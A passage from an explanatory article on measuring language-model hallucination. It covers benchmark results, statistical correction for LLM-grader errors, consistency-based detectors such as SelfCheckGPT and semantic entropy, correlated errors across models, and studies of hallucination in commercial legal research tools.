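Search halved Opus 4.5's average rate and reversed the order of the two models. But with search, GPT-5.2's rate on legal questions rose by two points, and Opus 4.5's rate on programming rose by three.

On research questions, search mostly removed made-up references. The share of claims with a faulty reference fell from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5. But many claims still cited a real source that didn't support them. These made up about 46% of GPT-5.2's claims without search and 45% with it, while for Opus 4.5 the share fell from about 45% to 23%. These shares are the content failure rate minus the reference failure rate, since a claim with a faulty reference also fails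 the content check.

Fan and colleagues suggest that models struggle to check details in research papers because they can't open PDFs from the links they find. They also observed that Claude cited encyclopedias more often than GPT did, while GPT found research papers more often. Some of the gap between the two models may therefore come from their choice of sources.

These rates are far higher than those from easier tests of long answers. On prompts from the FActScore and LongFact sets, OpenAI reports rates from 0.8% to 37.7% for seven models, including GPT-5, without browsing. With browsing, it reports rates from 0.6% to 5.7% for five of those models. Fan and colleagues chose obscure material because strong models make few errors on familiar topics, so HalluHard is best read as a stress test.

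HalluHard's rates are also less precise than 1,500 claims would suggest, because the claims come from 100 conversations and errors recur within a conversation. For example, when GPT-5.2 ran without reasoning, 34 of its 166 incorrect first-turn references reappeared later. If the 1,500 claims were independent, the 95% margin on a rate of 30% would be about 2.3 points. If the claims in each conversation were either all correct or all incorrect, it would be 9 points. The real margin is between the two.

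### How splitting changes the rate

If one of the 20 claims in an answer gives a wrong date and the rest are correct, the hallucination rate is 5% per claim and 100% per answer. Both rates are correct, but the per-claim rate suits a reader who wants to know how much of a text to distrust, while the per-answer rate suits a law firm that can't file a document with any error in it.

HalluHard measures hallucination per answer for programming and per claim in its other three areas. It grades each programming answer as a whole because a line of code that calls a function makes sense only alongside the code that defines it. An answer fails if it contains a single invented package, function or installation command. Fan and colleagues average this answer rate with the three claim rates, which makes the overall figure hard to interpret. With search, Opus 4.5's average rate is 8 points lower than GPT-5.2's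 as published, and 15 points lower if programming is left out (30.6% against 45.7%).

Sampling five claims per answer is a reasonable way to estimate a claim rate, but it can't give an answer rate. In the answer with one wrong date among 20 claims, a random sample of five would miss the date three times out of four.

A claim rate can also fall while the number of errors rises. On legal questions, Opus 4.5's hallucination rate was 46.2% at low reasoning effort and 44.8% at high effort. But the number of claims in the sample rose from 1,184 to 1,454, so the number of hallucinations rose from about 547 to 651. Longer answers may be more useful, which a claim rate doesn't measure. Fan and colleagues think sampling a fixed number of claims makes it harder to get a good score by writing less. It probably helps, but a model that makes only a few safe claims will still do well.

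### Correcting for the grader's errors

A grader can make two kinds of mistake, and the correction needs a figure for each. Its sensitivity is the share of real hallucinations that it flags. Its specificity is the share of sound claims that it passes. If $h$ is the true hallucination rate and $r$ is the rate the grader reports, then

$$r = h \cdot \text{Se} + (1-h)(1-\text{Sp})$$

The first term is the hallucinations it catches and the second is the sound claims it flags by mistake. Solving for $h$ gives

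$$h = \frac{r + \text{Sp} - 1}{\text{Se} + \text{Sp} - 1}$$

Epidemiologists have used this formula since the 1970s to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to models that grade other models. (They estimate accuracy rather than hallucination, so sensitivity and specificity swap places in their version.)

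If the grader's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, a reported hallucination rate of 30% means a true rate of 25%. Of 1,000 claims, 250 are hallucinations, and the grader flags 225 of them along with 75 of the 750 sound claims, for a total of 300. A reported rate of 12% means a true rate of 2.5%. The grader then catches 22 or 23 of the 25 hallucinations and wrongly flags about 97 of the 975 sound claims, so about four-fifths of its flags are false alarms.

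Low hallucination rates are the least reliable because false alarms can outnumber real hallucinations when nearly all the claims are sound. With 90% specificity, the grader would flag 10% of the claims from a model that never hallucinated. When most claims are hallucinations, the reported rate is too low because misses outnumber false alarms.

The same arithmetic applies to Vectara's lowest rate, Flash-Lite's 3.3%. If HHEM catches 80% of bad summaries and wrongly flags 2% of good ones, Flash-Lite's true rate is 1.7% and Gemini 3 Pro's is 14.9%, compared with its reported 13.6%. If HHEM catches 60% and wrongly flags 0.5%, the true rates are 4.7% and 22%. Gemini 3 Pro does worse in both cases, provided HHEM is equally accurate on the two models' summaries, but its rate is about nine times Flash-Lite's in the first case and less than five times in the second.

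### Why agreement with people is not enough

Fan and colleagues checked their grader against people, but they published agreement rates, not sensitivity and specificity. Two postgraduate students annotated about 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. The grader matched their consensus on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of decisions about content. The students agreed with each other on 92.5% of the content decisions. On legal questions, one annotator reviewed 100 of the grader's verdicts and agreed with 86% of those on content. This figure may overstate the grader's accuracy, since the annotator was judging verdicts the grader had already given.

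A grader with 88% agreement can overestimate or underestimate the hallucination rate. If 30 of 100 claims are hallucinations and the grader mislabels 12 claims, the measured rate will be 42% when all 12 errors are false alarms and 18% when all 12 are misses. Fan and colleagues published examples of both kinds of error.

A reader also cannot use the 88% agreement as both the grader's sensitivity and its specificity. A grader with 88% for both would flag at most 88% of a large set of claims, but HalluHard's grader flagged 96.9% of GPT-5-nano's claims about research. Its sensitivity on those claims must therefore be about 97% or more. If its sensitivity was also 97% on the claims that the students annotated, and half of those were hallucinations, 88% agreement would imply a specificity of only about 79%.

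The difference matters a lot for the best scores. Opus 4.5's rate of 29.6% on research questions with search would be corrected to 23% if both figures were 88%, but to 11% if they were 97% and 79%. Neither corrected rate is a reliable estimate, because the published checks don't show which pair of figures is more accurate.

### What a human-graded sample can supply

To measure the grader model's sensitivity and specificity, a tester has people grade some of the same claims and treats their verdicts as the truth. People need to check claims the grader passed as well as those it flagged, because any errors it missed are among the claims it passed.

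Both figures are then estimates from a small sample, and Lee and colleagues include their uncertainty in the confidence interval. Apart from some small-sample adjustments, the standard error of the corrected rate is

$$SE = \frac{1}{\text{Se}+\text{Sp}-1}\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n} + \frac{h^2\,\text{Se}(1-\text{Se})}{m_H} + \frac{(1-h)^2\,\text{Sp}(1-\text{Sp})}{m_S}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of claims the model graded, and $m_H$ and $m_S$ are the numbers of hallucinations and sound claims in the human-graded sample. With 1,500 claims, 100 human-graded examples of each kind, and 90% sensitivity and specificity, the reported 30% becomes 25%, with a 95% interval of about 18.5% to 31.5%. The reported 12% becomes 2.5%, with an interval of zero to about 10%.

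Ignoring the grader's errors would give a narrow but wrong interval for the second rate, from 10.4% to 13.6%. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, such intervals almost never contained the true value, while the corrected ones did about 95% of the time.

In the second example, over 90% of the variance comes from uncertainty about specificity, so having the model grade more claims barely helps. Having humans grade more of the sound claims helps more. Lee and colleagues' proposed allocation rule would divide a sample of 200 into about 24 hallucinations and 176 sound claims, which reduces the margin from 7.5 points to 5.8.

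A simpler option is to ignore the grader and use only the human grades. If people grade 200 random claims and the true rate is 2.5%, the margin on their estimate is about 2.2 points, much smaller than 5.8. Lee and colleagues calculate that, with a large human-graded sample and a grader with 90% sensitivity and specificity, the corrected rate is more precise than the human-only one if the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. If sensitivity and specificity are both below about 85%, the human-only estimate is more precise at every rate. The best models often have low rates on ordinary tasks, which makes the correction less useful for testing them.

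Whether real graders meet this standard depends on the task. On Chatbot Arena, where the grader predicts which of two answers people prefer, none of the seven models that Lee and colleagues tried was accurate enough to beat human-only grading, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

### When the grader treats models differently

Human grading is expensive, so a tester may want to measure the grading model's errors once and apply the same correction to every model tested. Lee and colleagues show that this works if the grader's verdict depends only on whether the answer is right. It fails if the grader is more lenient towards one model's writing style or detects one model's mistakes more easily.

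Suppose model A hallucinates on 10% of claims and model B on 12%. The grader catches 90% of both models' hallucinations, but wrongly flags 10% of A's sound claims and only 4% of B's. It will therefore flag 18% of A's claims and 14.3% of B's. If the tester measured the grader's error rates on A's claims and uses them to correct both models' results, the corrected rates will be 10% for A and 5.4% for B. The correction widens the false gap from 3.7 to 4.6 percentage points, and the worse model appears to hallucinate about half as often as the better one.

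Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this kind of reversal in real data. Gemma 4 31B and Mistral Large graded answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of academic subjects. Fiedler scored each grader by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 0 for a useless grader and 1 for a perfect one. In mathematics, Gemma 4 scored 0.64 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.67 on Qwen's. In biology it scored 0.18 and 0.53, so it was much worse at grading the model from its own family. Mistral Large had a similar gap in biology. One biology comparison that used a shared correction ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence.

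In simulations, the shared correction also gave less accurate results than no correction when the grader was poor and its quality differed enough between models. Fiedler therefore recommends that testers publish the grader's quality for each model, and the difference between models, with confidence intervals. Even if the interval for the difference includes zero, a shared correction may still be unsafe, because a small sample will often fail to detect a real difference.

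HalluHard could easily have this problem. The grader is told not to count a claim as a hallucination if it can't open the cited page, so a model that cites many inaccessible pages may get a lower hallucination rate. Claude tends to cite encyclopedias and GPT tends to cite research papers, which could also affect the grader's accuracy. Gemini is the clearest case, because the grader couldn't open the links that Gemini's web search returned, and Fan and colleagues had to leave out Gemini with web search.

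The best remedy is to human-grade a random sample of each model's own claims. A tester can then use a method called PPI++, which starts from the human-graded rate and adjusts it according to how the grader's verdicts on the sample compare with its verdicts on the full set:

$$\hat{h} = \bar{y} + \lambda\,(r_{\text{full}} - r_{\text{sample}})$$

$\bar{y}$ is the hallucination rate that people found in the sample, and the two values of $r$ are the grader's rates on the full set and on the sample. If people find hallucinations in 20% of the sample, and the grader flags 22% of the full set but 24% of the sample, the estimate with $\lambda = 1$ is 18%. The tester chooses $\lambda$ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the grader is poor, $\lambda$ is near zero and the estimate is roughly the human-only one.

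PPI++ performed better than the standard correction in Fiedler's simulations. Lee and colleagues prefer the standard correction because methods like PPI++ become biased when the human-graded sample has a different hallucination rate from the full set, as an old sample might. A fresh random sample of the same model's answers avoids this problem but takes more grading time. The HalluHard annotators needed around ten hours for about 120 claims, so at that pace, grading 200 claims for each of the 17 configurations would take roughly 280 hours.

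## Asking the same question many times: SelfCheckGPT and its successors

Answer keys and human graders cost money, and many questions have neither. But an outsider can ask a closed model the same question several times. If the answers contradict one another, the outsider can tell that at least one is false without knowing the correct answer.

### How SelfCheckGPT scores a sentence

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, built a detector on this idea. They reasoned that a model completing "Lionel Messi is a" will nearly always choose "footballer", because its training text made that connection many times. For "John Smith is a" it has many plausible professions to choose from, so repeated answers are likely to differ. The detector works as follows:

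1. Ask the question once at a temperature of 0, which gives the answer to be checked.
2. Ask it again 20 times at a temperature of 1, so that the answers can vary.
3. Take one sentence of the first answer and one of the 20 samples, and ask a language model whether the sample supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5.
4. Repeat this for all 20 samples and average the results.

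In symbols, the score of sentence $i$ is

$$S(i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} x_i^n$$

where $x_i^n$ is the verdict on sample $n$. If 15 of the 20 samples fail to support a sentence, it scores 0.75. A sample can fail to support a sentence by contradicting it or simply by leaving the matter out, so a true but minor detail in a long answer may get a high score.

Manakul and colleagues also tried four methods that use less computation to compare a sentence with the samples. One finds the word in the sentence that appears least often in the samples, and it worked surprisingly well.

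For the test, GPT-3 wrote 238 passages in the style of Wikipedia, mostly about people, and human annotators labelled all 1,908 sentences. About 73% contained an error. The measure was the area under the precision-recall curve. Random guessing scores the percentage of sentences that are of the type being detected, which is 73 for false sentences and 27 for accurate ones. SelfCheckGPT, which used only text, scored 93 and 67. Methods based on GPT-3's token probabilities, which require more access, scored at most 88 and 54.

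These figures come from an old model that was wrong most of the time, and a detector's flags are much less reliable when errors are rare. The method also takes a lot of computation, since checking 1,908 sentences against 20 samples each requires 38,160 comparisons. Using fewer samples reduces accuracy only slightly. When Manakul and colleagues used four, the correlation with human scores for whole passages fell from 0.78 to 0.76. GPT-6 Astra doesn't let developers set the temperature, so testers have to accept whatever variation the default settings produce.

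### Grouping answers by meaning

For short answers, it is simpler to count how many different answers the model gives. But "1973" and "It opened in 1973" are the same answer in different words, so *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) proposes grouping the answers by meaning first. Two answers go in the same group if a classifier finds that each implies the other. Semantic entropy is the entropy computed over these groups.

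Suppose a tester asks a model ten times when the Sydney Opera House opened. Six answers give 1973, three give 1974 and one gives 1959. The semantic entropy is

$$H = -(0.6\log_2 0.6 + 0.3\log_2 0.3 + 0.1\log_2 0.1) \approx 1.30 \text{ bits}$$

Ten answers with the same meaning would give 0 bits, and ten with ten different meanings would give 3.32 bits. Without the grouping step, ten differently worded answers that all meant 1973 would also give 3.32 bits, causing a false alarm.

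Farquhar and colleagues try to detect only confabulations, their term for false answers that are also arbitrary, and not false answers that the model repeats.

### What disagreement proves

The ten answers about the opera house also give a lower bound on the model's error rate. The building opened in only one year, so at most one group can be right. The largest group has six answers, so at least four of the ten are wrong. Seven are wrong if the true year is 1974, nine if it is 1959, and all ten if it is a year the model never gave.

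The same argument works for a whole set of questions. If a tester asks $Q$ questions $N$ times each, and $m_j$ is the size of the largest group of answers to question $j$, then

$$\text{share of wrong answers} \geq 1 - \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{j=1}^{Q}\frac{m_j}{N}$$

This bound requires no answer key and no assumption about why the model errs, but the different answers must exclude one another. "Paris" and "France" can both be right about where something happened, and a question that asks for an example of a prime number has infinitely many right answers. Abstentions aren't false, so they shouldn't count as a rival group. If the classifier splits answers with the same meaning into two groups, it creates a false disagreement, which can make the bound too high.

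Small samples are less of a problem. The largest group's share of a sample tends to overstate how often the model gives its most common answer, so the bound is too low on average.

Disagreement still gives only a lower bound on the error rate and should not be used as an estimate of it. Suppose model A gives the same false answer every time to 20 questions out of 100 and the same correct answer every time to the rest. Its error rate is 20%, but it never disagrees with itself, so the bound is 0%. Model B answers each question correctly nine times in ten and makes the same mistake the tenth time, so its error rate and its bound are both 10%. Ranking the models by disagreement would favor A, even though it is wrong twice as often.

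### False answers that repeat

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how often real models behave like A. They call a false answer a self-consistent error if the model's temperature-0 answer and 15 further samples all have the same meaning. They tested nine open models, from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about the same number of self-consistent errors or slightly more. A larger model's errors are therefore more likely to be ones that repeated sampling can't find.

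On inconsistent errors, semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 across four models and two question sets. On self-consistent errors, it was between 0.36 and 0.54, which is around chance or worse. Part of this follows from the definition, since Tan and colleagues selected errors on which the samples agreed. They didn't select correct answers this way, so some of those varied more than the errors did, which would explain the scores below 0.5. Detectors that use a model's internals also did worse on these errors, but stayed well above chance.

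GPT-3, an earlier model, often repeated false answers even when the prompt changed. In *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression*, Joo, Min and colleagues (2025) asked it each question twice, the second time with an opening such as "It must be" or "I am not sure but it could be" already in place. The second answer matched the first 83% to 90% of the time when the first was true, and 33% to 48% of the time when it was false. The extra query therefore exposed more than half of the false answers but missed the rest.

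The best evidence on closed models comes from *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), which analysed 265,000 answers, mostly from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. Fifty-three participants in a graduate course collected the answers, each asking each question 50 times. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers up to 999.

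On GPQA, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of these high-agreement cases, or 37% of all cases. Overall, the majority was wrong in 52% of cases, so about seven in ten of its wrong majority answers came with high agreement. GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller model, gave answers that agreed less but was right slightly more often (52% against 48%).

These results also show that the lower bound can be far below the true error rate. On GPQA, an average of 89% of GPT-4.1's answers to each question matched the majority answer, so disagreement alone proves only that at least 11% of its answers were wrong. On AIME, agreement averaged 46%, which proves an error rate of at least 54%, and the majority answer was wrong 83% of the time. The bound is more useful on AIME partly because a model that is guessing can choose from a thousand numbers instead of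 four letters. Ding also found that some of the agreement on GPQA came from a preference for certain positions in the list of options. Testers can reduce this effect by shuffling the options.

GPT-4.1 answers without a long chain of reasoning, so newer models may do better. When GPT-4.1-mini was told to reason step by step, the share of high-agreement cases in which the majority answer was wrong fell from 39% to 28%. But a smaller check on three Claude models, including Opus 4.7, also found high agreement on wrong answers. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends semantic entropy as a safety gate for medical use. Such a gate would stop many arbitrary answers, but it would let through false answers that the model repeats and make them look trustworthy.

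### Rephrasing the question

Rephrasing a question can expose an error that a model repeats. In *SAC3*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) asked a model whether 3691 is a prime number. It kept answering no, with the explanation that 3691 is divisible by 7 and 13, or by 7 and 19. When they asked whether the only factors of 3691 are itself and one, it correctly answered yes.

SAC3 automates this. A language model writes several versions of the question and checks that they mean the same as the original. The tested model then answers each version several times. SAC3 compares each question-answer pair with the original pair, because "no" to one version can mean the same as "yes" to another. The score is the share of pairs that conflict with the original pair. A second model, called the verifier, can answer the same questions to supply more pairs.

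Rephrasing can also raise the lower bound on the number of wrong answers. If a model says three times that 3691 isn't prime, the answers are consistent, so they don't reveal an error. But if it also gives three answers to rephrased questions that imply 3691 is prime, at least three of the six answers must be wrong.

SAC3 had AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.77 on two sets of open-ended questions, 0.14 and 0.07 higher than comparing repeated answers to the original question. It scored 0.99 and 0.97 on two sets of yes-or-no questions, but these were artificial. In the set about primes, for instance, every number was prime and the false answers were stock denials that Zhang and colleagues had written. They also describe the opposite failure, in which a model's first answer can be right while its samples at a higher temperature are wrong, so the detector flags a true answer.

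### What a second model adds

A cleverer formula probably wouldn't get much more out of repeated answers to the same question. Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) observed in *Verify when Uncertain* that most of these detectors start from the same information, a table showing how strongly each sampled answer implies each of the others. Semantic entropy uses the table to group the answers, while a simpler score averages the disagreement between pairs. In the opera house example, 46 of the 100 entries agree (36 + 9 + 1, counting each answer's agreement with itself), so the simpler score is 0.54.

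To find the limit of this approach, Xue and colleagues trained a neural network on such tables, with the correct labels attached, to learn whatever formula worked best. The best existing detector came very close to the network's AUROC for each of three open models on two question sets. The network's AUROC is only an approximate ceiling, since a different network might have done better, but the result suggests that existing detectors already extract most of the useful information in the tables.

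Using a second model as a verifier adds new information. With Llama-3-70B in this role, AUROC rose by up to 0.10 on two question sets and 0.07 on a third, averaged over the models it checked. Even a weaker model could help check a stronger one.

To save money, Xue and colleagues call the verifier only when the first model's answers are neither very consistent nor very inconsistent. This kept 95% of the gain while cutting verifier calls by 14% to 28%. The saving is modest, and the average doesn't show which errors the method misses. If the first model gives the same wrong answer every time, that answer never reaches the verifier, although these are the errors a second model is most needed to catch.

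### Errors that models share

A second model helps only when it doesn't make the same mistake. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

$$\text{share both accept} = ab + \rho\sqrt{ab(1-a)(1-b)}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the shares of false claims that the first and second model accept, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept 4%, so the second model rejects 80% of the false claims that the first accepts. In tests of text answers from open models, the average correlation was 0.25. With that correlation and the same 20% rates, both models accept 8% of false claims, and the second rejects only 60% of those the first accepts.

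The correlation can be higher still between strong models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. In a second collection, of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Ding likewise found that GPT-4.1 models and the two smaller Claude models picked the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain.

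Tan and colleagues' data look more encouraging: Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' 60%, because they counted only questions that both models got wrong, while the 9.6% includes questions that Llama answered correctly or inconsistently. Tan and colleagues' questions were also open-ended, which allows more possible wrong answers. A tester can therefore expect a second model to expose many of the first model's repeated errors on questions like these, and fewer on multiple-choice tests or when both models are very accurate.

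Choosing a more accurate second model may help more than choosing one from a different company. In the example above, lowering the correlation from 0.25 to 0.15 reduces shared errors from 8% to 6.4%, while halving the second model's error rate reduces them to 5%. Gorbett and colleagues found something similar using classifiers that read the internals of open models. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, shared errors rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

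Taking a vote among several models doesn't solve the problem either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4%, but a tester without an answer key couldn't have known which one.

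Contradictions can still prove that two models share some errors. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so if both models accept both claims, they have made the same error. After correcting for a tendency to say yes, this method caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in text answers. In the rest, at least one model accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which can't be distinguished from a correct verdict without knowing the answer.

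### Repeatability in 2026

In two tests from 2026, researchers asked current models the same questions repeatedly and compared the responses with known correct answers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), from Google DeepMind, contains 544 prompts that most people find easy, grouped into families of four closely related prompts. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them.

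The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but they were right every time on an average of only 85.8% of the families. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4%. Small error rates add up when every answer must be right. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time.

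All five models also got at least one correct answer in every family. This suggests that many of their failures were inconsistent, and repeated sampling can expose such failures, but a model that always solved one version of a task and always failed another would produce the same result. The scores are weak evidence of everyday hallucination rates, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models had failed it in four tries, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception.

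Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* covers questions closer to ordinary use. The British fact-checking charity asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks, and its staff checked the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. Many answers were accurate and consistent, and no model repeated the main false claims about the more sensitive subjects. In a few cases the answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model abandoned a coherent answer.

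Twenty-two questions are too few to give a precise hallucination rate, however many times the models answer them. If a model got two of the 22 wrong, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1% to 29%, even if the questions were a random sample. Repeating a question over weeks also makes disagreement between answers weaker evidence of hallucination, because both answers can be right if the facts changed in between. A company may also update its model during that time.

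Repeating a question can miss the more common problems that Full Fact found. Some models presented outdated information as current, and some presented rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. If a model quotes last year's benefit rate every day for ten weeks, its answers are consistent, and only someone who looks up the new rate will notice the error.

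## Legal research products and made-up citations

In most of the tests so far, the tester chose the model and wrote its instructions. When a law firm buys an AI research tool, the vendor does both and also connects the model to a database of cases and statutes. The firm types a question and gets an answer with citations, so it can only measure the product as a whole.

Most of these tools use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches the database for documents that seem relevant and gives them to the model along with the question. Vendors promoted this as a cure for hallucination. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free linked legal citations", and an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, said that RAG reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

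### The Stanford study

In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested these claims on LexisNexis' Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. The group, mostly at Stanford University, released a first version of the study in May 2024.

The researchers assembled 202 queries. Eighty were general research questions, 70 depended on a particular jurisdiction or a recent change in the law, 30 were about simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. One of those 22 was a request for a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise reach solar panels. The researchers copied 40 queries from a bar exam course and an existing benchmark, and wrote or adapted the rest.

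Magesh and colleagues preregistered the study on 22 March 2024, depositing the queries with an outside registry before running them. This stops testers from keeping only the queries that make a product fail. Preregistration doesn't make the queries typical, and the researchers say they chose challenging ones and weren't trying to estimate the hallucination rate in everyday legal work.

Graders with legal training read every answer. The study illustrates the rules with possible answers to the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage:

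| Answer | Grade |
|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right | Accurate |
| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning | Hallucinated |
| No | Hallucinated |
| Yes, with no citation | Incomplete |
| A refusal to answer | Incomplete |

Magesh and colleagues count a true statement as a hallucination if the answer cites a real source that doesn't support it. They call such answers misgrounded, and argue that these may be more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to spot. When someone asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, it named a real case that another judge had decided. The citation was "hallucination-free" in the sense that it linked to a real document. A tool could meet that standard by citing *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer, even when the case was irrelevant.

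To check the grading, another grader who hadn't seen the original grades marked 48 of the answers again and agreed on 85.4% of them. Cohen's kappa adjusts this for the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The reported kappa of 0.77 implies a $p_e$ of about 37%. A kappa of 0.77 is good for difficult legal judgments, but two trained people still disagreed on about one answer in seven.

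### Results

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, out of accurate and hallucinated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had about the same hallucination rate, but mostly because Ask Practical Law AI so often failed to give a complete answer. When it did give one, that answer was more than twice as likely to contain a hallucination as a complete answer from Lexis+ AI.

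With 202 queries, the 95% interval is about 12% to 22% for Lexis+ AI's hallucination rate and 27% to 39% for Westlaw's, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Some of the gap probably comes from answer length, since Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's 219, and a single error is enough to count an answer as hallucinated. If Lexis+ AI wrote 350-word answers with the same number of errors per word, its rate would be about 26%, which would close roughly half the gap.

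All three products hallucinated less than GPT-4, which answered without a legal database. But the researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which probably discouraged it from declining. They couldn't see or change the instructions inside the commercial products, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RAG.

The products showed which documents they had retrieved, which gave the researchers some evidence about what caused the hallucinations. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations and 20% of Westlaw's. Faulty reasoning contributed to 28% of Lexis+ AI's and 61% of Westlaw's. In one answer, Westlaw's tool cited a Supreme Court case for the opposite of what the court had decided. These diagnoses are tentative because the researchers couldn't see which passages had reached the model.

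### The dispute over Westlaw

The first version of the study had no results for Westlaw's research tool. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) reports that critics objected to the researchers' comparison of LexisNexis' general research product with Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only a collection of guides, checklists and articles. The researchers replied that they had asked for the Westlaw tool three times and that Thomson Reuters had refused.

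The products answered some questions differently. The Practical Law tool accepted the false premise that Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*. When Greg Lambert of the law firm Jackson Walker put the same question to the Westlaw tool, it correctly answered that she didn't.

LexisNexis objected too, saying that its own analysis showed a much lower hallucination rate, that the researchers had defined hallucination broadly, and that it had upgraded the product after the tests. But it also used the study in a marketing piece, *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, to promote Lexis+ AI as giving accurate answers more than three times as often as the Thomson Reuters product. That ratio came from the disputed comparison with Practical Law.

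Thomson Reuters then gave the researchers access to the Westlaw tool. They ran the queries between 23 and 27 May, and Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024) added the results on 30 May. Westlaw was accurate about twice as often as Practical Law, but it also hallucinated nearly twice as often.

Thomson Reuters replied that its internal tests showed an accuracy of about 90%. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. The company suggested that the Stanford queries included types of questions that its customers rarely or never ask.

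That could explain part of the difference between 90% and 42%. Real customer questions are better for estimating everyday performance, and only the vendor has them. But Magesh and colleagues found that hallucination rates were also high on general research questions, which are the main use of these tools. They have released half of their queries, answers and grades, and are keeping the other half private for future tests. Thomson Reuters gave only a percentage, so outsiders can't check how strict its graders were.

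The two sides also meant different things by hallucination. Mike Dahn, the Westlaw executive who had said "nearly zero", meant made-up case names and statutes. *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* (Dahn, 2024) later proposed the word "errors" instead, because people often define hallucination narrowly as fabrication. A product that almost never invented a case could still be counted as hallucinating on a third of the Stanford queries if it often misdescribed real cases.

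### Later tests of legal products

The Stanford figures are now largely outdated as product ratings. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* notes that the study doesn't cover LexisNexis' Protégé, released in January 2025, or Westlaw's CoCounsel, released that August.

Vals AI's *VLAIR*, published in October 2025, tested three smaller legal products and ChatGPT on 200 research questions from law firms. At least two lawyers or law librarians scored each answer without knowing which product it came from. The legal products averaged 80% for accuracy, the same as ChatGPT, but scored six points higher on the quality of their sources. Lawyers working without generative AI scored lower than all four products on both measures.

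An 80% score doesn't imply a 20% hallucination rate, because the scores include partial credit and some products failed to answer. Vals AI also grades sources separately, so an accurate answer with an irrelevant citation may lose points only on the source score.

The results probably overstate the industry's performance, because Vals AI tests only vendors that agree to take part and lets them withdraw before publication. *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders were all absent. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025) reported that LexisNexis had withdrawn from an earlier Vals AI report on other legal tasks. LexisNexis said that a product upgrade had made the results out of date, much the same objection it had made to the Stanford study.

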